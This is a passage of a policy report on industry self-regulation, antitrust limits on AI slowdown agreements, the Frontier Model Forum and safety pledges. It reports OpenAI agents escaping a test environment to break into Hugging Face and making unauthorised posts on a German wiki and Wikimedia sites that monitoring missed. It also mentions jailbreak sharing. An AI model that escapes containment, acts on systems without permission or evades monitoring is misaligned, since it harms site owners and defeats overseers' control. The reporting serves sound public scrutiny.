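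Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel tubing, met with other steel companies to plan the proposal's defeat. Together they recruited 230 new members to attend and vote against it. Allied's 155 recruits included sales agents, employees of divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on memberships and attendance. At the meeting, their organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them.

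A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million for sales it lost because the code excluded its product, and antitrust law tripled the award. Allied relied on a doctrine that protects companies that lobby the government, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. It argued that influencing the code was effectively lobbying, since so many governments adopted it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two because the association was a private body and many of the people who voted on the code had a financial interest in the outcome.

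The steel companies claimed that burning plastic tubing could release toxic fumes in tall buildings. They may have been right, but a vote by people who mostly didn't understand the technical arguments could not settle the question. The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit the public if the procedures prevent members with something to sell from biasing the result.

### How banks moved LIBOR

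The London interbank offered rate (LIBOR) was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. The British Bankers' Association, a trade association, ran it from 1986. At its peak, loans, mortgages and other contracts worth at least $300 trillion used it to calculate interest, so a small change in the rate could shift large sums between the parties.

For the dollar rate, each of 16 banks estimated every morning what it would have to pay for a loan. A data company discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the middle eight. The method was meant to stop a single bank from distorting the rate, but it only limited how much one could.

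Suppose the banks submit 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 percent and so on, up to 2.15. The middle eight run from 2.04 to 2.11, and their average is 2.075. Then suppose the bank that would honestly submit 2.10 submits 1.90 instead. The calculation discards the false figure as one of the four lowest, but 2.03 moves into the middle group in place of 2.10, and the average falls to 2.06625. If the bank owes three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion, it saves about $219,000.

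Lowering the rate further would have required a false figure from a second bank, because an even lower figure from the first would have made no difference. If the bank at 2.11 also submits 1.90, the average falls to 2.055 and the saving grows to $500,000. Discarding extreme figures therefore gave traders a reason to seek help at other banks, and some did.

Derivatives traders at Barclays and other banks asked the colleagues who submitted LIBOR estimates to raise or lower them to suit the traders' bets. Customers who had taken the other side of those bets lost money. During the 2007–2009 financial crisis, banks also submitted low estimates to appear healthier than they were. In April 2008 a Barclays employee told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the bank was not posting "an honest LIBOR". The bankers' association reviewed the rate that year but kept its basic design. Most members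 of the committee that oversaw LIBOR came from the banks.

In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay UK and US authorities about $450 million. UBS paid $1.5 billion that December and Deutsche Bank $2.5 billion in 2015, and the total for all banks reached about $9 billion. Appeal courts later overturned the convictions of several traders, including that of Tom Hayes, which the UK Supreme Court quashed in July 2025. Those rulings did not undo the banks' settlements.

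Britain made running LIBOR a regulated activity in 2013, and a subsidiary of the exchange operator ICE took over from the bankers' association in February 2014. The reforms also delayed publication of each bank's estimate by three months. Same-day publication had encouraged banks to lie, because no bank wanted to be seen paying more than the others.

Banks now lent to one another too rarely to provide real prices, and a new administrator could not change that. Regulators eventually abandoned the dollar rate, and banks stopped submitting estimates for it in June 2023. Its main replacement uses records of actual overnight loans, so a bank can no longer move the rate just by submitting a false estimate.

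### The cigarette advertising code

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) soon proposed health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. In April the largest cigarette companies announced their own code, which prohibited advertisements aimed at people under 21 and health claims without scientific support. The companies hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to review their advertisements and authorized him to fine them up to $100,000.

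The code looked stronger than most, with fairly clear rules, an administrator from outside the industry and substantial fines. But it did not include the FTC's proposed requirement to tell customers that the product might kill them. The industry and its allies in Congress also used the code to argue against letting the FTC act. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on packs but barred the FTC and the states from requiring one in advertisements until mid-1969.

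Two of the companies had left the code by the end of 1967, and Meyner never fined anyone. That year the FTC told Congress that the industry's self-regulation had been ineffective. Still, the code had given legislators a respectable reason to wait in 1965, and the companies gained four years without warnings in their advertisements. The code may not have decided the 1965 vote, since tobacco-growing states had plenty of influence.

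An agreement among rivals to hold back can benefit them even when it looks like a sacrifice. In 1969, with the ban on FTC action about to expire, the cigarette companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio, and asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so they could stop together. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 1971. The companies may not have lost much, because broadcasters had been giving free airtime to anti-smoking messages to balance the advertisements, and most of those messages disappeared too.

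### Warning signs

In each of the first three cases, people with a financial interest controlled the decision, and the victims had no independent body to complain to.

| Rule | Who controlled the decision | What outsiders could not see | Who heard complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASME boiler code | An insurer's executive, working with a rival of the victim | Who had written the question and the answer | A subcommittee chaired by the rival's executive |
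| Electrical code | Whoever came to the meeting, including 230 recruits | Little, since the vote was open | The association's own board |
| LIBOR | The banks that submitted estimates | What the banks would really have paid | A committee made up largely of bankers |

Another sign of capture is a rule that burdens outsiders much more than members. Steel companies, for example, lost nothing when the code excluded plastic. The cigarette code shows the opposite danger, a rule that burdens members so little that it is mainly useful for delaying other measures. Long negotiations can also cause delay, as the years spent on Do Not Track suggest.

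None of these signs proves capture. INPO keeps its inspection reports secret, browser makers hear no outside appeals, and a screening law would cost careless DNA suppliers more than careful ones. It matters more whether someone without a stake in the rule can check how members use it. The nuclear regulator runs its own inspections, and anyone can search the public logs of web certificates. The Nasdaq dealers who avoided odd-eighth quotes met in private committees, but academics could catch them because the dealers' quotes were public.

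### What US law lets competitors agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. A company that breaks it may have to pay three times the damage it caused, and the worst violations are crimes. Read literally, the law would forbid almost any contract, so courts treat agreements in one of two ways.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering the companies' reasons. The main examples are agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Most other agreements come under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it has benefits for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would achieve the same benefits. If the argument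 is still unresolved, the court weighs the harm against the benefits.

Safety counts for less in this test than one might expect. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally serves the public, so competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was bad for their industry.

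The ruling on the engineers' rule, which kept clients from comparing prices, still leaves room for safety standards. A common test for fire resistance, for example, helps buyers compare products, so it can improve competition.

Two statutes give extra protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which expanded a 1984 law, requires courts to judge joint research and production ventures under the rule of reason. If companies notify the government of their venture and later lose an antitrust suit over it, they owe only actual damages instead of triple damages. A 2004 law extended the same treatment to standards bodies.

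Neither statute gives much protection to companies that want to slow development together. The 1993 Act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture. The 2004 law protects the standards body but not the companies taking part in it, and a small group of leading developers might not qualify as a standards body.

### Threat information, common tests and slowdowns

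The antitrust risk for AI developers depends largely on what they agree to do.

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about attacks on AI models | Usually lawful | Including prices, release dates or training plans |
| Adopt a common test for dangerous capabilities | Rule of reason | Designing the test to favour members, or refusing to deal with developers that fail it |
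| Slow down development | Possibly illegal per se | Firm limits, duties to notify rivals and penalties |

If an AI developer discovers a trick that gets chatbots to explain how to make a nerve agent, it can warn its rivals without revealing its future prices. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC advised that companies could usually share information about cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns. But the Justice Department takes a strict view of exchanges that reveal business plans. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports the department's position that sharing information can be illegal even without an agreement to fix prices, and even if the data do not identify individual companies.

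A common test resembles an ordinary technical standard as long as each developer decides for itself what to do with the result. The antitrust risk grows when members attach consequences to failing. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that gas companies refused to supply fuel for its burner because their association had not approved it. The manufacturer alleged that the tests were arbitrary and that its competitors had influenced them, and the Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead. Cloud companies that jointly refused to serve any developer that failed a test could face a similar claim. A gatekeeper has more freedom when it acts alone, as Apple did when it limited the lifetime of web certificates.

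An agreement to slow development is the hardest kind to defend under antitrust law, because it limits what the companies produce. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on that model and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once the danger is under control.

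Felstead sees little risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, since Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. Separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had an agreement.

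Courts have some reason to be suspicious even when companies say they need more time. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest US carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls for more than a decade. The carmakers had told California they could not fit exhaust devices before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent manufacturers in 1964, they found they could have their own ready for the 1966 models. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. An AI slowdown could likewise hold back safety improvements if it stopped developers from competing to make their models more reliable.

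### The September 2026 calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Pressure grew in August, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its work, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer could control and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

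On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. He also asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would let competitors discuss certain safety questions without requiring officials to take part. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the slowdown the same day. But Altman wrote that the companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption to start reassuring the public.

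Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking Congress for regulation.

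The plaintiffs will have to prove that an agreement exists. Musk replied only "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), which sets no limit on anyone's research. Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier", but his specific promise was to give outside evaluators the same access Anthropic had offered. Even so, the lawsuit shows that companies can face legal costs for discussing a slowdown in public.

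US officials responded coldly to the idea of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. He thought they were seeking barriers against new competitors. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

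The request seems to have grown beyond Amodei's narrow waiver. AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" here means keeping competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, also accused its US rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance, according to *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026). Critics make a similar charge against the planned SAFA.

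Mistral also has a commercial interest, since a developer that is behind would lose its chance to catch up if everyone slowed down equally, but would gain if only the leaders slowed down.

European officials have sent mixed signals. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the EU would bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace their work (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). The next day the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said in New York that competition itself reduces the danger, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior US official at the event was more open than Ferguson had been, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

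The Commission could not give developers the kind of waiver Amodei wants, because it stopped exempting individual agreements in 2004. Companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits outweigh its harm to competition. Constantin points out that the Commission's only special guidance of this kind for standards agreed between competitors concerns sustainability. Companies can still ask the Commission for an informal letter on a new legal question, which would reduce their uncertainty but not give them immunity.

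### Whether antitrust law is the real obstacle

Felstead argues that antitrust law can prevent useful agreements even if the companies would eventually win in court. Before then, they might face years of litigation, claims for triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, whom a friendly federal government can't restrain. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against an agreement that a judge would have allowed.

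Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thought an exemption from the law was unnecessary. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously and gives no count, so it is more useful for their arguments than as a poll. One expert thought a standards body could address safety within existing law. Another opposed an exemption because industries had often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a "business review letter", in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement.

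The sceptics are probably right that existing law lets developers share threat information and use common tests, provided they keep business plans out of the discussion and don't punish outsiders together. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators without an antitrust exemption. A binding agreement to slow down carries a real legal risk, and a business review letter would not remove it, because private plaintiffs and states could still sue. But a developer that doesn't want to slow down can also use the law as an excuse, so removing the legal risk wouldn't necessarily produce an agreement.

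New guidance could clarify which collaborations between competitors are legal. US antitrust agencies withdrew their old guidelines on the subject in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, proposes that new guidelines presume that genuine joint AI research is good for competition if it is limited to activities such as research and testing. Such a presumption would help developers study a danger together, but it wouldn't let them agree to stop building more powerful models.

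Developers can also jointly ask Congress for a compulsory slowdown, because the lobbying doctrine that failed to protect Allied Tube does protect direct requests to the government. Felstead notes that companies that obeyed such a law would not be conspiring. Congress ended the cigarette companies' broadcast advertising by statute, rather than by exempting an agreement among them from antitrust law.

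When US law lets competitors restrain one another, it usually requires a public official to supervise them. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange could fix its members' commissions without breaking antitrust law, because the SEC had the power to review them. In 2015 the Court refused antitrust immunity to a North Carolina dental board that had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, because most of the board's members were practising dentists and no state official had actively supervised the decision.

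The Defense Production Act provides another way for companies to coordinate under public supervision. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not achieve the same purpose, and officials monitor the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic. A president could try to use it for an AI slowdown, but the Trump administration wants US developers to move faster than China's.

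## What frontier AI developers' forums and pledges have produced

The leading AI developers set up a joint safety body and signed safety pledges with governments before they discussed a slowdown. These efforts have produced reports, research grants and a private channel for warnings about attacks. It is much harder to find cases where the efforts made a company do something it would not otherwise have done. Four of the largest developers have weakened their promises to stop work if their models became too dangerous.

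### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six were still its only members in May 2026. xAI (also called SpaceXAI), Mistral and the Chinese developers have not joined.

The FMF's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a developer some months behind the leaders could qualify for membership. The FMF's *Membership* lists the other conditions. An applicant must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, support outside research, and help to fund the FMF for at least three years. It must also have a safety review that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". The criteria don't set a level of danger at which a member must delay a release, or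 a penalty for ignoring its own guidelines.

The FMF is a non-profit business association funded by its members' fees, and each member has a representative on its board. At least four of the six representatives work in policy or public affairs, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Nobody from outside the industry sits on the board, whereas the securities dealers' association had to give outsiders a majority in 1996. The FMF says it does not lobby, but it comments on draft government guidance, and its executive director submitted written testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, *The AI Security Landscape*, 2026).

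The FMF's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, while the nuclear industry's INPO has a budget of about $110 million. With $3 million, the FMF can hold workshops and publish reports, but it could not regularly send teams of specialists into six technology companies to observe their work.

### What members tell one another

In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

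- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse.
- Threats are attempts to steal a model or tamper with it, including details of who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or acting without human control.

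Only member firms receive the information. They may use it for nine safety or security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. If Google sends Meta a new jailbreak, for example, Meta may train its model to resist the jailbreak but may not use the information to make the model more attractive to customers. The FMF says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

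The FMF has published only a general account of the results. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, and that the FMF had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The FMF's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, claims "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" in the first year but gives no example.

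Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but the FMF could safely publish how many warnings its members exchanged and how quickly they fixed the flaws. Until it does, outsiders can tell that the companies shared information but not whether their models became safer.

The exchange also serves the members' commercial interests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the FMF to share information about Chinese competitors that try to copy their models by collecting their answers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Such copying hurts all three companies, so their cooperation against it is weak evidence that they would tell one another about their own embarrassing failures.

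The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. In July 2026, more than 30 companies formed a separate, Nvidia-led security alliance. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*).

### Reports and grants

Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 briefs and five technical reports that the FMF had issued by the end of July 2026. They cover subjects such as how to test a model for knowledge of biological weapons and what a safety framework should contain.

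The founding members and several philanthropists also set up the AI Safety Fund, which the FMF now manages. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. The second group was chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, one of the second-round recipients, is developing ways to detect AI agents that scheme against their users.

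The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Developers and regulators can use it to see whether a model is becoming dangerous. But a test makes the public safer only if a developer runs it and responds to a worrying result by adding safeguards or holding back the model. The FMF's annual report lists the test among the forum's achievements but mentions no release that a member changed because of it.

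### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed a year later. They promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish their models' abilities and limits. Finally, they promised to research social harms and use AI against problems such as disease. The promises were to last until laws covered the same issues, but the White House appointed nobody to check them.

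At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise to governments. Each would publish a safety framework, with risk limits it set itself, by the next summit in February 2025. A company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those limits.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. The team looked for evidence in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

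The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero and none got full marks.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The companies had not promised to publish evidence on most of the commitments, and a company that secures its model weights well may prefer not to explain how. The scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but eight of those made no models that produce either. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

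Some of the promises were also easy to keep. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. High scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence that the pledge changed anything.

### What the scorecards show about membership

The six FMF members had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. This doesn't prove that the FMF improved its members' conduct, because the forum admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines. Members are also mostly large companies with the staff to produce such documents. The scoring favoured them slightly, since companies got one of the 30 points largely for belonging to the FMF.

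The newest comparable scorecard, from July, is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction was a D+.

| | White House commitments | AI Safety Index |
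|---|---|---|
| Latest evidence | December 2024 | June 2026 |
| Companies | 16 | 9 |
| Scale | 0 to 100 percent | 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+) |
| Average | 53 percent | 1.27 |
| Range | 13 to 83 percent | 0.33 to 2.66 |
| Average of FMF members | 74 percent | 2.07 |
| Average of other companies | 41 percent | 0.64 |

The index covers only four of the FMF's members, leaving out Microsoft and Amazon. It also depends more on the graders' judgement than Wang and colleagues' questions do, because each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute also has strong views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

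The two scorecards can't show whether companies improved between 2024 and 2026, because they measure different things. The index can be compared with its previous edition, from winter 2025. Of the eight companies in both, Meta got a better grade, three got the same grade and four got a worse one. Some grades may have fallen because more powerful models need better safeguards, even if the companies' practices did not get worse.

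### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model at each level would need. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

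The Seoul pledge helped make publishing frameworks more common by giving companies a deadline, and the FMF's guides helped by giving them something close to a template. Laws in California, New York and the European Union then drew on the frameworks, so a practice that began at one company became partly compulsory. But in July 2026, more than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging two signatories of the pledge, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), to publish full frameworks.

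The frameworks also seem to have changed some of the developers' conduct. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, including filters on dangerous requests and tighter security. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of the policy, has described how much effort these protections took. That effort would not have been needed if the policy had only described what Anthropic was already doing, though the company might have built some of the protections anyway to reassure customers or avoid lawsuits.

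### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. In 2023 the company allowed itself to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, was much looser and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025.

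Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise altogether.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, with an exception for competition | No promise to pause |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by a foreign state | Required at a higher level of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
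| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic also published a list of safety goals but said they were not "hard commitments". It promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they worked better than its own and cost about the same.

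Anthropic gave two main reasons for easing its safety restrictions. If it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The old policy also discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports.

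According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders believe that Anthropic broke its word. Some of them now expect no AI company to keep a safety promise that seriously interferes with its business. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but came to see the policy change more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They still worry about losing the old promise, which would have made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. A report that admits to a high risk and then justifies the release would attract much less attention.

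The free-riding problem in Anthropic's first reason is real, but competitors were just as free to ignore Anthropic's example in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026 its models were much closer to the levels at which the promise would become hard to keep. As Williams and Freund point out, a company that thinks only collective action can solve the problem should also campaign harder for regulation.

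Anthropic could make the change without anyone else's consent, and it says it issued three more versions of the policy between April and the end of May. The new reports don't give outsiders much control either, because the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. An independent reviewer has to examine a report only in narrow circumstances.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, and some companies cited what their competitors might do. All of them belong to the FMF, and weakening such a pledge doesn't appear to break its membership criteria, which require only a review process that might delay a release. The companies could promise jointly to pause, but that would carry antitrust risks that separate promises avoid.

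### The incident OpenAI kept quiet

For about two months in 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI wrote thousands of posts on a little-used German wiki without permission. Two outside researchers found the posts by searching the web, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's own announcements had not revealed the incident, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it on 4 September.

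Accounts differ on how long OpenAI had known about the incident. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the posts. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that OpenAI knew before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which would make the delay at least about two months. Part of the evidence is that computers at OpenAI had visited the wiki just before the posts stopped. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) puts the delay at "many months".

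OpenAI described the wiki incident as a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system did not do what its developers intended, and said it resembled cases it had already disclosed. It said the industry had no standard for reporting such events. It promised to publish a reporting framework within weeks and said it was working with dozens of regulators (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

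The point about standards is partly fair. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but Constantin notes that posts on a neglected wiki don't clearly fit either category. Still, OpenAI didn't need a standard in order to tell the public. Three years earlier, it had also helped found the Frontier Model Forum, whose purposes include developing common safety practices.

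In its brief on incident reporting, published that May, the FMF had recommended that companies report serious incidents to governments under precise definitions and deal with near misses mainly through voluntary sharing. It warned that broader reporting duties could discourage companies from sharing early signs of trouble. The FMF is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting", according to its slides for a government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

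The wiki incident was the kind of early sign that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) wanted companies to share voluntarily. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI told the other five members. Even if it did, the agreement restricted the information to members, and Hugging Face was not one. In US aviation, by contrast, any pilot can read the database of voluntary safety reports.

Government requests did not reveal the incident either. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when. EU rules give a company up to 15 days to report a serious incident, so the date would help show whether a legal duty had worked better than a voluntary commitment.

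Outside investigators could not fill the gap because their work did not cover the wiki. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face breach without taking payment from OpenAI. Its investigation focused on one week in July and left out earlier incidents. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI kept the wiki out of the inquiry. Even an independent auditor can miss a problem if the company chooses what it may examine.

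OpenAI did disclose the Hugging Face breach in July, so voluntary disclosure sometimes works. But the victim was a well-known company that could have gone public itself, while hardly anyone was watching the wiki. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that a search of its own sites had found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. The edits were not on pages that ordinary readers see, and the foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Many smaller websites don't have the staff for such a search.

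## The 2026 accord and the plans for a frontier AI self-regulator

OpenAI explained its silence about the German wiki by noting that the industry had no common standard for reporting such incidents. By the end of September 2026, the leading developers had two projects that might produce one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a self-regulator, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), but had not launched it by early December. The three companies also signed a White House accord with Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Each signatory promised to check its own safety controls and hire an outside auditor, but faces no penalty for breaking the accord.

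### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US body to test the most powerful AI systems before they are released to the public. He wanted it modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of stockbrokers, rather than set up as a new federal agency. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying its funding should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry". He wanted the body to be able to hire top engineers and pay for the computing power that large tests require.

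The White House drafted an executive order to create a similar body, which government and industry would run together, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted federal oversight at first. The order then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, which is compatible with pressure from the two executives. Officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

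OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They kept FINRA as their model but dropped the public agency that supervises it. FINRA's power over brokers comes from federal law, and SAFA would need another source of power.

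### What SAFA would do

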